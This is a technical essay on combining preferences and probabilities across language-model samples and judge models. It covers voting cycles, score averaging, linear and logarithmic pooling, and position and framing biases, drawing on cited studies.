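The guarantee against cycles depends on each sample being consistent. If a model switches criteria from pair to pair, every sample can contain the same cycle, and then even a unanimous vote has one. Requiring a supermajority can also leave a system with an option that most samples rank below the one it started with. If 40% of samples rank the options A B C, 30% B C A and 30% C A B, then A beats B and B beats C with 70% each. A system that starts with C will switch to B and then to A. It won't switch back to C, because the 60% of samples that prefer C to A fall below the threshold.

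Judges can leave pairs undecided too. In *Voting with the Graph*, the judge prompt that produced the most ties cut the share of sets with cycles from 6.7% to 2.3%, but the judge's accuracy fell from 85.7% to 76.8%. The paper attributes the lower cycle rate to the judge giving fewer verdicts that could form a cycle.

Wentworth later rejected his own claim that incomplete preferences have no downside. *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), which he co-wrote, describes a committee whose first member ranks pepperoni above mushroom above anchovy, while the second ranks anchovy above pepperoni above mushroom. Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but the first vetoes any swap from mushroom to anchovy and the second vetoes any swap from anchovy to pepperoni. Suppose that half the time the committee has mushroom and is offered anchovy, and half the time it has anchovy and is offered pepperoni. With the vetoes,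 it keeps what it has. If both members give up their vetoes in advance, it ends up with anchovy half the time and pepperoni half the time. Both members prefer this, because it replaces mushroom with pepperoni. If one kind of offer is more common than the other, the members can keep the chance of anchovy the same by dropping one veto only some of the time.

The essay presents this as an intuitive argument, not a full proof. It assumes that the members expect the same offers and can commit in advance. Samples can't bargain, but a developer can get the same result by deciding in advance how the system will treat undecided pairs. The argument applies whenever the system prefers one option to another and can't rank a third against either. It therefore doesn't apply when the system can't rank any pair, as happens with the suppliers' samples under a rule requiring unanimity.

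It does apply to the suppliers if the threshold is two thirds. The system then prefers B to C, as 75% of the samples do, and is undecided between A and each of the others. Following the essay's method, the developer would let the system swap C for A and A for B, which gives the complete order B A C. This is Borda's order again, and it goes against the 65% of samples that prefer A to B and the 60% that prefer C to A. The case for it is also weaker than in the pizza example, because moving from C to B goes against the quarter of samples that prefer C.

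## Is averaging scores more coherent than counting votes?

One way to rule out cycles is to have each sample rate the options, say out of ten, then choose the option with the highest average rating. If A's average is higher than B's and B's is higher than C's, then A's is higher than C's. In this table, three samples rate three suppliers.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample 1 | 9 | 6 | 2 |
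| Sample 2 | 5 | 8 | 7 |
| Sample 3 | 5 | 3 | 6 |
| Average | 6.3 | 5.7 | 5.0 |

The samples rank the options as in Condorcet's example, so majority votes on each pair form a cycle, but the averages rank A above B above C. If C goes out of business, A still leads B, because neither average used C's scores. Arrow's theorem doesn't apply here, since it covers only rules that work from rankings. However, averaging places A above C even though two of the three samples rate C higher.

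### What the averages need

Averaging scores guarantees a ranking without cycles only if an option's score does not depend on the other options. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, distinguish pointwise scoring, in which a judge model sees one text at a time, from pairwise scoring, in which it scores two texts in the same prompt. With pairwise scoring, A may get one score next to B and another next to C. If A gets 7 to B's 6, B gets 7 to C's 6 and C gets 7 to A's 6, the scores form a cycle, and averaging more samples won't remove it.

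The system also has to reuse the same scores in every comparison. If it draws a fresh batch of ratings each time, A's average will vary slightly, and options of nearly equal quality can still form a cycle.

Average scores can't form a cycle, but the ranking they give means little if the samples use the scale differently. If one sample spreads its ratings from 1 to 10 and another uses only 6, 7 and 8, the first has much more influence on the average. One remedy is to rescale each sample's ratings so that its best option gets 1 and its worst gets 0. But when only two options are on offer, every sample then gives a 1 and a 0, and averaging becomes a majority vote. Comparing the three suppliers above in pairs therefore produces the same cycle as before.

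### How votes and averages part ways

Suppose five samples each rate options X and Y.

| | Sample 1 | Sample 2 | Sample 3 | Sample 4 | Sample 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 6 | 6 | 6 | 1 | 1 | 4.0 |
| Y | 5 | 5 | 5 | 9 | 9 | 6.6 |

Three samples prefer X by one point and two prefer Y by eight, so X wins the vote but Y has the higher average. The median also gives each option one number, but it is higher for X, at 6 to 5.

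The average is the better guide only if each step on the scale matters equally. If 6 is the pass mark and little else matters, X is arguably the better choice, because it passes in three samples and Y passes in two. Wang, Zhang and Choi point out that the average assumes a linear scale, while the median gives the same ranking whatever the sizes of the steps.

The count also depends on whether each sample rates both options. If separate samples rate X and Y, we can compare every X rating with every Y rating. X then wins only when its rating is 6 and Y's is 5, which happens 36% of the time, so Y wins 64% to 36%. Wang, Zhang and Choi call the difference between these two shares the probability of superiority, and note that it can be intransitive, as with the dice whose averages are all equal. A system that scores every option separately can therefore still produce a cycle if it counts wins instead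 of averaging the scores.

### Harsanyi's argument for adding up scores

In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi gave an argument for combining preferences by addition. He assumed that every member of a group maximises expected utility over lotteries with known probabilities, that the group does too, and that the group is indifferent between two lotteries whenever all its members are. He proved that the group's utility must then be a weighted sum of its members' utilities, plus a constant.

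By the indifference assumption, the group's utility for a lottery depends only on the list of the members' expected utilities. A 50/50 mixture of two lotteries has a list halfway between theirs. Because the group also maximises expected utility, its utility for the mixture must be halfway between its utilities for the two lotteries. The same reasoning applies to mixtures with other odds, so the group's utility must be a linear function of the members' expected utilities.

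Combining scores without adding them can make a system prefer an option that every sample scores lower than the alternative. Suppose two samples give option A utilities of 1 and 0, option B utilities of 0 and 1, and option C utilities of 0.4 and 0.4. A rule that judges each option by its lowest score prefers C to A and C to B. If the system maximises expected utility, it must then also prefer C to a coin toss between A and B. But the coin toss has an expected utility of 0.5 under both samples, compared with 0.4 for C.

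The theorem assumes that everyone agrees on the probabilities, but samples often disagree, and pooling both beliefs and values raises the problems described earlier. The theorem also doesn't determine the weights. Utilities have no natural unit, so multiplying one sample's utilities by ten changes none of its choices but gives it ten times the influence in an unweighted sum. Sen showed in 1970 that Arrow's impossibility result still holds for scores if they can't be compared between people.

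Equal weights are easier to defend for samples from one model, since nothing distinguishes one sample from another in advance. But ratings out of ten are not utilities in Harsanyi's sense unless they also predict choices between gambles. A sample that rates three options 2, 5 and 8 might still choose the middle one over an even chance of the best and the worst.

### Averaging comparisons

Some systems have no separate scores, only the probability that a model picks A over B. They can average the log-odds, L(A,B) = ln[p(A,B)/(1−p(A,B))], across several models or prompts. L(A,B) is positive when the choice favours A. In a cycle, L(A,B), L(B,C) and L(C,A) are all positive, so their sum is too. A cycle is therefore impossible if the log-odds add up along A, B and C:

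$$L(A,B) + L(B,C) = L(A,C)$$

This equation holds in the Bradley-Terry model, where each log-odds is the difference between two scores. If it holds for every model in a pool, it also holds for their average log-odds. Otherwise, the averaged preferences can form a cycle even when every model has a consistent ranking.

| | L(A,B) | L(B,C) | L(C,A) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1: A B C | 1 | 1 | −1 |
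| Model 2: B C A | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| Model 3: C A B | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| Average | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

Each model picks the higher-ranked option of every pair 73% of the time (a log-odds of 1), however far apart the two are in its ranking. The averages favour A over B, B over C and C over A, each with a probability of 58%. If each model's log-odds added up along its ranking, its log-odds for its first option over its last would be 2 instead of 1. Each −1 in the table would become −2, and the averages would all be zero.

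Wang, Song and colleagues (2025), in *TrustJudge*, tested a related method on judge models. For each pair of responses, they added up the judge's probabilities of a win, a tie and a loss over both presentation orders and took the most probable result. With Llama 3.1 70B as judge, 4.4% of groups of five responses contained a cycle or contradictory ties (such as A equal to B and B equal to C, but not A to C), compared with 15.2% for a baseline that declared a tie whenever the two orders disagreed. With the much smaller Llama 3.2 3B, the share was 17.8%, compared with 54.7% for the baseline. Some violations remained, as one would expect when the probabilities describe pairs of responses rather than single responses.

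### Averaging probabilities

For factual questions, a system can pool the samples' probabilities for each answer. The market square example used both standard methods, the weighted average (the *linear pool*) and the weighted geometric mean (the *logarithmic pool*):

$$P_{\text{lin}}(x) = \sum_i w_i\,p_i(x) \qquad\qquad P_{\log}(x) = \frac{\prod_i p_i(x)^{w_i}}{\sum_y \prod_i p_i(y)^{w_i}}$$

Here $p_i(x)$ is sample i's probability for answer x, and the weights $w_i$ add up to 1. For a yes-or-no question, the logarithmic pool averages the log-odds.

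Suppose three samples give an event probabilities of 0.01, 0.7 and 0.8. With equal weights, the linear pool is their average, 0.503. The logarithmic pool takes the geometric mean of their odds (about 0.0101, 2.33 and 4), which is 0.455, and converts it back to a probability, 0.455/1.455, or 0.31. The logarithmic pool moves further toward 0.01 because odds of 1 to 99 express much stronger evidence than odds of 4 to 1. That helps if the low probability reflects something relevant that is absent from the other samples, and hurts if it results from a misreading of the question.

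The linear pool has the advantage of *marginalisation*: the pooled probability of "A or B" is the same whether the system adds the probabilities of A and B before pooling or after. The logarithmic pool lacks this property. Suppose a machine has a fault in one of three parts. One sample gives the parts probabilities of 0.01, 0.495 and 0.495, and another gives 0.495, 0.01 and 0.495. The logarithmic pool gives part 3 a probability of 78%. But if the only options are "part 3" and "another part", both samples give part 3 a probability of 49.5%, and so does the logarithmic pool. The linear pool gives 49.5% in both cases.

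The 49.5% answer isn't obviously better. If the samples have separate reasons to rule out parts 1 and 2, only part 3 is left. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) gives a similar example, in which a monster is under one of three beds. The ideal forecast puts almost all the probability on bed 3, but the linear pool gives it only 49.98%.

*Some Problems for Convex Bayesians* (2013) goes further and argues that the marginalisation property is a defect because it wastes information. In its example, someone consulting two professors about Richard Nixon also asks whether Nixon is an extraterrestrial. If one professor gives this a positive probability, the questioner will ignore that professor's other answers. A pool with the marginalisation property and fixed weights can't adjust in this way.

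The logarithmic pool, by contrast, is consistent with Bayesian updating, as the market square example showed. *Composite Bayesian inference* (2015) describes a special case in which the system rules out some answers and rescales the rest to add up to 1. The ratios between the remaining pooled probabilities do not change, which matters for menu independence.

The linear pool can reverse the order of two answers when a third is ruled out. Suppose one sample gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.04, 0.06 and 0.90, and another gives 0.54, 0.44 and 0.02. The averages are 0.29 for A and 0.25 for B, so A leads. If C is ruled out and each sample's remaining probabilities are rescaled to sum to 1, the probabilities for A become 0.40 and 0.55, which average about 0.48, so B now leads. The logarithmic pool puts B ahead of A before and after C is ruled out.

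According to *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022), no pooling formula can satisfy both marginalisation and consistency with Bayesian updating. Copying a single sample would satisfy both, but it doesn't combine the samples. The paper also cites statisticians who reject these requirements because a pooled distribution isn't any one person's belief and needn't behave like one. This objection is weak for a system that acts on its pooled probabilities, because the system faces the consequences of inconsistent bets just as a person would.

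*LLM-Prior* (2025) recommends the logarithmic pool for combining probability distributions from several language-model agents. One reason it gives, besides updating, is that this pool preserves log-concavity, a property of bell curves and many other single-peaked distributions. If one agent's estimate is a bell curve around 0 and another's is a bell curve around 10, both with a standard deviation of 1, the linear pool has two peaks. The logarithmic pool is a single bell curve around 5, also with a standard deviation of 1. A single peak is easier to work with, but this one puts nearly all the probability on values that both agents rated as almost impossible.

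The logarithmic pool has a good record on human forecasts. *No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses* (2022) cites two studies in which it performed very well on real data. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* states that it typically beats the linear pool, although the linear pool often beats more elaborate methods.

### Do averaged scores pick better answers?

Wang, Zhang and Choi compared two ways of getting a score from a language-model judge. A judge that rates a text from 1 to 9 assigns a probability to each score, and its rating can be either the most probable score (the mode) or the probability-weighted average. They tested GPT-4o and three small open-weight models on pairs of texts for which people had chosen the better one. The average was more accurate in 92 of 120 cases. When GPT-4o scored each text separately without explaining itself, its accuracy on the RewardBench benchmark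 was 84.0% with the mode and 88.0% with the average. For Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy was 72.2% with the mode and 79.3% with the average.

Most of the difference came from ties. The mode gave both texts the same score in 17% of pairs for GPT-4o and 35% for Llama, and each tie counted as half a point. In the other pairs, the two methods had similar accuracy. The probability of superiority did about as well as the average (87.8% for GPT-4o and 78.9% for Llama), so using the average avoided cycles without losing accuracy.

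Asking the judge for an explanation before the score usually made the averages less accurate. With Llama, accuracy fell from 79.3% to 72.7%. Once the judge has written an explanation, its score probabilities depend on that line of reasoning and no longer reflect the scores that other explanations would have led to. Averaging the scores from many sampled explanations might recover that information, but Wang, Zhang and Choi did not test this.

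Lail and Markham (2026), in *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques*, averaged sampled scores. Language models rated four responses to each of 1,753 requests from RewardBench 2, one response at a time, on a scale from 1 to 10. GPT-5.4 picked the right response 71.7% of the time with one call per response and 81.5% with the average of eight calls. Smaller models gained more, and most of the improvement came from the first three calls.

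Ties explain much of this gain too. Lail and Markham, who work at the evaluation vendor Composo AI, counted every tie for first place as a wrong answer, and ties fell from 20.4% of requests with one call to 4.5% with eight. If every tie had included the right response and been settled by a coin toss, accuracy would have been about 82% with one call and 84% with eight. Averaging may therefore help a system that breaks ties at random by much less than ten points.

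They also tried to give the calls a common scale by first showing the judge another response and its score. This raised accuracy by one to two points with one call per response but changed it by at most 0.2 points with eight, so averaging probably removes most of the scale differences between calls to the same judge. The result is weak evidence about pools of different models, where one judge may be consistently more generous than another.

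### Weighting votes by confidence

Votes can also be weighted by each sample's confidence, without asking for ratings. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) tested seven ways of doing this. Six each used a different signal of confidence, such as the probability of the answer or the length of the reasoning, and the seventh combined all six. Eight open-weight models answered 1,171 questions from five benchmarks, with eight samples per question. After correction for the number of tests, none of the 280 combinations of method, model and benchmark was significantly better than a plain majority vote. Without the correction, only five passed the usual 5% threshold, fewer than the 14 expected by chance.

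Weighting the votes changed the result in only 1.5% of cases, and the weighted vote was right in 56.3% of those. When seven of eight samples agree, the eighth needs more than seven times the average weight of the others to win. Samples from reasoning models agree especially often, even on mistakes. Althoubi ran two Qwen3 models with reasoning on and off, and in all ten comparisons two wrong answers to the same question were more likely to match with reasoning on.

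A high answer probability from Qwen3 8B predicted a correct answer with reasoning off, but a mistake with reasoning on. After the model has reasoned to an answer, the probability mostly reflects how firmly it has settled on that answer. Althoubi tested only weighting with eight samples, so larger pools or discarding unconfident samples could still help.

*Compare to Correct* reports better results from a different use of the same kind of information. *Compare to Correct* takes every pair of samples with different answers and records which was more confident. Each answer u gets an advantage $s_u$ between −1 and 1, which is its average result against the other answers, with more weight on those that have more votes. Its final score is

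$$\text{votes}_u \times e^{s_u}$$

If three samples answer A and two answer B, and each B sample is more confident than any A sample, then A scores 3/e (about 1.1) and B scores 2e (about 5.4). With two answers, the correction can overturn majorities of up to about seven to one.

Averaged over 33 combinations of model and benchmark, the correction raised accuracy by about two percentage points. For Qwen3 8B on the 2024 AIME competition, a plain vote over 32 samples scored 81.5%, a vote weighted by confidence scored 81.7% and the corrected vote scored 86.7%. The small difference between the plain and weighted votes fits Althoubi's finding that weights do little. The correction's gain of about five points amounts to fewer than two more right answers, because the competition has only 30 problems.

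The correction produces one score per answer, so its ranking can't contain a cycle within one set of samples. But each score depends on which other answers appear. Suppose A has three samples with confidences of 0.9, 0.2 and 0.2, and B has three with 0.8, 0.8 and 0.1. A wins five of the nine comparisons and ranks first. If two more samples answer C with confidence 0.5, A wins two of its six comparisons with C and B wins four, so B moves ahead of A.

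### When scores and choices disagree

A system may use both scores and comparisons, for instance by rating suppliers to make a shortlist and then asking which of two to hire. Wang, Song and colleagues measured how often a judge's ratings conflict with its own direct comparisons. With ratings out of five, Llama 3.1 70B had conflicts in 23.3% of pairs and GPT-4o in 28.0%. The *TrustJudge* method, which asks for ratings out of 100 and takes their probability-weighted average, lowered these figures to 14.9% and 22.6%.

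Some of the improvement comes almost automatically from having fewer ties. Two responses with equal ratings count as a conflict whenever the comparison names a winner, and averages from a 100-point scale are rarely equal. GPT-4o still contradicted itself on more than a fifth of the pairs, and ties are less likely to explain those conflicts.

Models' choices and prices conflict more systematically when they evaluate gambles. In a 2026 experiment, Claude Opus 4.7, DeepSeek V4-Pro, Gemini 3 Flash Preview and GPT-5.5 chose between a safer bet and a riskier one with a larger prize, such as an 80% chance of $5 and a 20% chance of $20. In separate calls, they named a selling price for each bet. The models often chose the safer bet but put a higher price on the riskier one, as people did in psychology experiments in the 1970s.

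If a share q of the choices favour the safer bet, and the safer bet gets the higher price with probability r, then a random choice and a random pair of prices disagree with probability

$$q(1-r) + (1-q)r$$

With q = 0.8 and r = 0.35, this disagreement rate is 59%. Across 28 pairs of bets, it averaged 48.4% at the models' lowest reasoning settings and 30.7% at the highest. Random answers would give 50%, so these rates alone don't show a systematic conflict. The gap between q and r is better evidence. It is the least disagreement that any pairing of the answers could produce, and it averaged 34.2% at the lowest settings and 27.1% at the highest. The models rarely contradicted themselves when one bet was better in every respect.

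One explanation is that a question about price draws attention to the size of the prize, while a choice draws attention to the chance of winning. The models may also have learned the pattern from texts about the human experiments. The test could not distinguish between these explanations.

Drawing more samples would not remove such a conflict, because the safer bet would still win the vote and the riskier one could still have the higher average price. Suppose a system values the riskier bet at $5 and the safer one at $4, and trades at those prices. It would buy the riskier bet for $5, swap it for the safer one because that wins the vote, and sell the safer one for $4. It would lose a dollar each time, even though its votes and its prices each give a consistent ranking.

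## Does pooling over wordings and option orders remove framing effects?

In the gambling experiment, the models favoured one bet when asked to choose and the other when asked for a price. Smaller changes to a prompt, such as swapping the two options or rephrasing the question, can also change what a model picks. A system can try to cancel these effects by asking in several ways and pooling the answers. This works better for option order than for wording, because a developer can list every order of a few options but not every way to word a question.

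### Every order can be listed

If a system gives every order of the options the same number of samples and pools them, its choice probabilities can't depend on the order in which the user supplied the options, because every starting order leads to the same set of prompts. This holds for any model, however biased. A pair of options has only 2 orders to sample, three options have 6 and four have 24, but ten have about 3.6 million.

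A method that takes less compute rotates the options, so that A B C D becomes B C D A, C D A B and D A B C, and each option appears once in each position. The pooled result is the same for any starting order within the rotation, but it may differ if the user starts from D C B A. Khan, L and Misri (2026), in *Bits or permutations?*, measured the remaining order effect in two very small models. An order from one rotation and an order from the reversed rotation gave different answers 42% of the time for Qwen3-0.6B and 28% for Qwen3-1.7B. Averaging over all four orders in each rotation cut this to 19% and 15%. Part of the remaining disagreement may come from the order of neighbouring options, since A comes directly before B in three of the four rotated orders and in none of the reversed ones.

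### Two orders of one pair

Suppose a model would pick A over B with log-odds d if position had no influence, and that listing an option first adds b to its log-odds. With F(x) = 1/(1+e^{−x}), the model picks A with probability F(d+b) when A comes first and F(d−b) when it comes second. The pooled probability is

$$\bar p(A,B) = \tfrac12\left[F(d+b) + F(d-b)\right]$$

The average of F(d+b) and F(d−b) is above one half when F(d+b) is greater than 1 − F(d−b), which equals F(b−d). Because F always increases, that happens exactly when d + b > b − d. The position effect b cancels, leaving d > 0. A large enough vote over both orders therefore picks the option the model would favour without the position effect, even if b differs in size or direction from pair to pair. If those preferences fit a ranking, the votes do too.

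Strong stochastic transitivity holds after pooling if the position effect b is the same for every pair, because the pooled probability is then a single increasing function of the score difference d. If b varies between pairs, it can fail. For example, suppose A, B and C have scores of 2, 1 and 0, and position matters only when A is compared with C, with b = 3. The pooled probabilities are 0.73 for A over B, 0.73 for B over C and 0.63 for A over C. Voting still ranks A above B above C, but a test would reject the hypothesis that a single score per option explains these choices.

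Averaging the log-odds of the two orders instead of the probabilities avoids this, because (d+b) and (d−b) average to exactly d. Zhang, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *BayesJudge*, use this to separate a judge model's position bias from its preferences. The calculation needs the probabilities, because with samples alone, an order in which all 20 answers agree gives infinite log-odds. *BayesJudge* avoids this problem by assuming that each judge's position bias is the same on every item and estimating it from many swapped pairs. That assumption is doubtful. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) reports significant position effects on 24 of 29 questions for both of its judges, although one of them, GPT-4.1-mini, favoured the first answer on only 17 of the 29. This pattern would be expected if the effect changed direction between questions.

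Strong position effects also make tied votes common. With d = 1 and b = 5, the model picks A 99.8% of the time when A comes first and 1.8% of the time when it comes second, for an average of 50.8%. If a system draws ten samples in each order, the vote is a tie 82% of the time. At temperature zero, the vote is always a tie because the two orders give opposite answers. If the system breaks ties by taking whichever option is first in its database, the order effect returns.

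A tie of this kind is useful because it can indicate an unreliable verdict. *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) compared four judge models' verdicts with reference answers. The judges' original verdicts agreed with the reference on 60% to 69% of pairs when the verdict stayed the same after a swap, but on only 47% to 51%, about chance, when it changed.

### How strong is the position effect?

The size of the effect varies widely by model. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) swapped the order of the answers in 1,120 pairs and found inconsistent verdicts on 25.3% of them for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, 44.4% for a small Qwen3 model and 76.2% for Llama 3 8B. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) showed 21 judges each pair in both orders and measured how far the first answer's win rate was from 50% for each judge. The gap ranged from 0.2 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 19.2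 for Qwen 3 8B.

On exam questions, a model's score can depend on the positions of the correct answers. Jeong, Kim and Whangbo (2025), in *SCOPE*, moved the correct answers to the positions that Claude 3 Haiku picked least often, and its accuracy fell from 67% to 53%. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, put every correct answer in the same position, repeated this for each of the four positions, and compared the scores. With direct answers and no examples in the prompt, the gap between the best and worst positions was 15.3 points for Qwen3-1.7B and 3.6 points for GPT-5.2. The gap was larger for the 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 (12.1 points) than for the 8-billion-parameter version (6.6 points), although they conclude that larger models are less biased. When the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning, GPT-5.2 had a gap of 3.6 points in English and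 20.8 in Chinese.

Li and colleagues also found that position barely affected DeepSeek-V3.2 after extended reasoning. This may not carry over to preference questions. A model that has worked out the right answer has a large d, which position can't easily overcome, but when two options are nearly equal to the model, a small b is enough to decide the choice.

### Flips and leans

A win rate near 50% for the first position doesn't mean that a judge's verdicts are stable. Ok, Park and Lee (2026), in *One Bias Score, Two Factors*, show why. Suppose a model answers every question once under each rotation of the options. If it sticks to one option, that option visits every letter once, so its answers are spread evenly over the letters. Only questions where the chosen option changes can make the letters uneven. The overall unevenness is therefore a product:

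$$\text{std}(f) = \text{flip rate} \times \text{positional skew}$$

Here f is the share of all answers that choose each letter, and std is the standard deviation. The *flip rate* is the share of questions whose chosen option changes with the option order. The *positional skew* is the standard deviation of the letter shares, computed only on those questions.

With two options, the gap can't exceed 0.5. If every verdict names a winner, Qwen 3 8B's gap of 0.192 means its verdict changed with the order on at least 38% of pairs. Gemini 2.5 Pro's gap of 0.002 requires changes on only 0.4% of pairs, but a judge that flips often could have the same gap if it favors the first answer on some pairs and the second on others.

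Across 41 open-weight models and 12 benchmarks, Ok and colleagues found that the flip rate fell sharply as accuracy rose (rank correlation −0.95), and that the skew followed the model's preference for particular letters. They compared two remedies. The first estimates the letter preference and divides it out of each answer's probabilities. The second asks each question with its options in one order and then in reverse, and multiplies each option's two probabilities.

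| Remedy | Accuracy gap between correct-answer letters | Pairs of models that swap ranks with the order | Change in accuracy | Change in share of questions always answered with the same wrong option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.7 points | 15.4% | – | – |
| Divide out letter preference | 9.6 | 15.4% | +0.5 points | +0.3 points |
| Pool an order with its reverse | 8.2 | 10.6% | +2.8 | +6.2 |
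| Both | 5.3 | 10.6% | +2.9 | +6.6 |

Pooling answers from the original and reversed option orders cancels only part of the bias. Reversing four options swaps A with D and B with C, so it removes a preference that rises or falls steadily from A to D but leaves a preference for the outer letters over the inner ones. Pooling also made many answers stable but wrong. In about nine out of ten of those cases, the wrong option was already the model's most frequent choice, so pooling over orders failed in the same way as voting over samples.

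### Balanced or random orders?

Many systems shuffle the options for each sample instead of balancing the orders exactly. Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026), in *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, compared the two methods for judges that pick a score from a list of described scores. They found that a score's position in the list affected how often judges picked it. On one dataset, Gemma 3 27B picked the last-listed score 31.4% of the time and the first-listed score 11.5% of the time, although each score appeared equally often in each place. GPT-OSS 20B leaned toward the first-listed score.

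With ten readings per item, balanced and random orders agreed with human ratings about equally well, and their correlations differed by at most 0.015. Both did better than ten readings in a fixed order when the judge was strongly biased. The first three orders gave about two thirds of the improvement and the first five gave 85%, while repeating one order ten times gave only 8%.

The result supports random orders for evaluating a model over hundreds of items, where lucky and unlucky shuffles average out, but they can't average out in a single choice. In the earlier case with d = 1 and b = 5, 20 samples in random orders tie only 18% of the time, compared with 82% for balanced orders. But the winner under random orders is close to a coin toss, because it depends mainly on which option happened to come first more often. Balanced orders are better for a single choice between two options, because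 the frequent ties show that the model has no firm preference.

Xu and colleagues also found that switching from a fixed to a balanced order changed the highest-rated of four candidates on 15% to 41% of prompts. Position bias probably explains only part of this, because using several orders also breaks ties. At temperature zero, repeated ratings in a fixed order are nearly identical, so average scores stay close to whole numbers and candidates often tie. Averaging over several orders gives fractional scores, which tie less often. GPT-OSS 120B showed almost no overall position bias, but its top candidate still changed on 21% to 38% of prompts.

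### Wordings have no complete list

The result of pooling over paraphrases depends on which ones the developer chooses and how much weight each gets. *Framing* is a difference in wording that leaves the facts the same, such as describing an outcome by lives saved or by lives lost. In *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models* (2026), several model families chose between the same two options under two logically equivalent wordings. Option B got 4.3% of replies under the first wording and 68.8% under the second. If the replies to both are pooled equally and those that picked neither option are dropped, A wins with 60%. If two of every three prompts used the second wording, B would win with 52%.

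Pooling over option orders does not remove framing effects. *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (2026) tested Jev, an AI decision model that returns a choice along with probabilities, on a choice between a certain outcome and a risky one. Describing the outcomes as losses instead of gains raised the probability assigned to the risky option by 32.5 percentage points when the certain option came first and by 36.1 when it came second, so averaging over both orders still leaves a shift of 34.3 points. Jev still chose the certain option 97% of the time, down from 100%, so a vote over its choices would have hidden the shift.

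Pooling over paraphrases can also leave framing effects in place if every paraphrase keeps the same frame. *Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (2026) rewrote its prompts in a conversational style for three models, and the average shift toward risk between the gain and loss versions was 0.363 both before and after the rewrite. *Framing Matters* (2026) compared changes of framing with ordinary paraphrases by counting how often each changed a model's decision. Value-laden language changed decisions 21 percentage points more often than paraphrasing did, and describing a different period of time changed them 9 points more often. Making the story more vivid changed them no more often than paraphrasing did.

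The rest of the prompt also matters. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) found that changing the deployment context (the description of the setting the model is working in) significantly shifted decisions in 37% of the comparisons, compared with 10% for rewording the question. *Words Speak Louder Than Order* (2026) found that, for Gemma 4, the framing of a text's source had about four times the effect of the text's position. A system that balances option orders may therefore be correcting the smaller effect.

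There is no neutral set of weights for gain and loss wordings, or for any other frames. A developer can choose which frames to include, give each a fixed share of the samples and record the results for each frame separately. The pooled choice will then at least be the same each time, although another developer who uses different shares may get a different choice.

### A transitivity test on moral values

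Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, tested how pooling affects the consistency of a model's choices. They used short scenarios in which someone violates one of seven moral principles: physical care, emotional care, fairness, liberty, loyalty, authority or sanctity. In a physical care scenario, for example, a boy sets traps to kill stray cats, and in a loyalty scenario, an ambassador jokes abroad about the stupidity of Americans. The models saw two scenarios at a time and had to answer "1" or "2" to indicate which was morally worse.

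The researchers used six blocks of seven scenarios, from more to less severe, each with 21 pairs. Showing every pair in both orders gave 12 sets of 21 choice probabilities per model, or 60 sets for the five models. The researchers read the probabilities from the model's first token, so the results contain no sampling noise. All the models ran without reasoning.

They tested each set against the weak condition, a stricter version in which every pair follows one ranking with at least 90% probability, and a mixture of rankings. The last column shows the result of averaging all 12 sets for each model.

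| Model | Weak condition | At least 90% on every pair | Mixture of rankings | All 12 sets averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 10 of 12 | 6 of 12 | 5 of 12 | Weak condition and mixture |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 9 | 0 | 5 | Weak condition and mixture |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 7 | 1 | 3 | Weak condition and mixture |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6 | 0 | 0 | Weak condition and mixture |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 4 | 1 | 0 | None |
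| Total | 36 of 60 | 8 of 60 | 13 of 60 | |

Only 0.24% of the possible patterns of majorities among seven options are rankings, so 36 of 60 is far more than chance would produce. But the rankings were unstable. Reversing the order of the scenarios changed the ranking, or the set of violations where there was no ranking, in 26 of the 30 combinations of model and block. In eight, it changed whether the weak condition held.

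In the fifth block, for example, Gemini's rankings under the two option orders agree on only one of the 21 pairs. On the other 20, Gemini favored the same answer number in both orders, even though that number referred to a different scenario each time. Yet both sets of choices pass the weak condition. A model that always answers "1" would also pass if the researcher always lists the principles in the same sequence, since its choices would reproduce that sequence. A ranking from a single option order is therefore weak evidence that the model has a preference.

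### Noise removed or an order invented?

After averaging, four of the five models had a ranking, and these were very similar. Wasson and colleagues call this an *aggregation artefact*, an order that averaging creates and that the individual sets lack. They state that the pooled rankings of GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok match none of those models' separate rankings. However, their detailed results show that GPT-5.2's pooled ranking matches the one it gave for the fourth block in both orders. The pooled rankings of DeepSeek, Grok and Gemini match none of their separate rankings.

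The pooled fit to a mixture of rankings is the weakest evidence of real structure. Averaging sets that all fit a mixture always gives another that fits, and averaging sets that don't fit can also give one that does. Pooling also pulls probabilities toward one half, where they fit a mixture easily. Where Gemini's answers followed the position of the options instead of the scenario, averaging the two orders tends to cancel the effect, which helps explain why none of its 12 separate sets fit but the pooled set did.

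The argument that pooling removes noise is stronger for the weak condition. If position only shifts the log-odds by b, in opposite directions for the two orders, averaging the orders recovers the direction of the underlying preference. The pooled rankings are also close to some of the separate ones. For both DeepSeek and Grok, the pooled ranking differs from one of the model's fourth-block rankings only by a swap of two neighbours.

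However, the average also covers six blocks with different scenarios. The sanctity scenario has a drunk man propositioning people in a bar in one block and a morgue worker eating pizza off a corpse in another, so a model can rank sanctity differently in the two without contradicting itself. The scenarios also differ in severity, and human ratings of them offer another explanation for why the models agree. The first row of the next table ranks the principles by their average human rating across the six blocks.

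| | Ranking, worst violation first |
|---|---|
| Human severity ratings | Physical care, sanctity, emotional care, fairness, liberty, authority, loyalty |
| GPT-5.2 and Gemini, pooled | Physical care, sanctity, liberty, fairness, emotional care, authority, loyalty |
| DeepSeek, pooled | Physical care, liberty, sanctity, fairness, emotional care, authority, loyalty |
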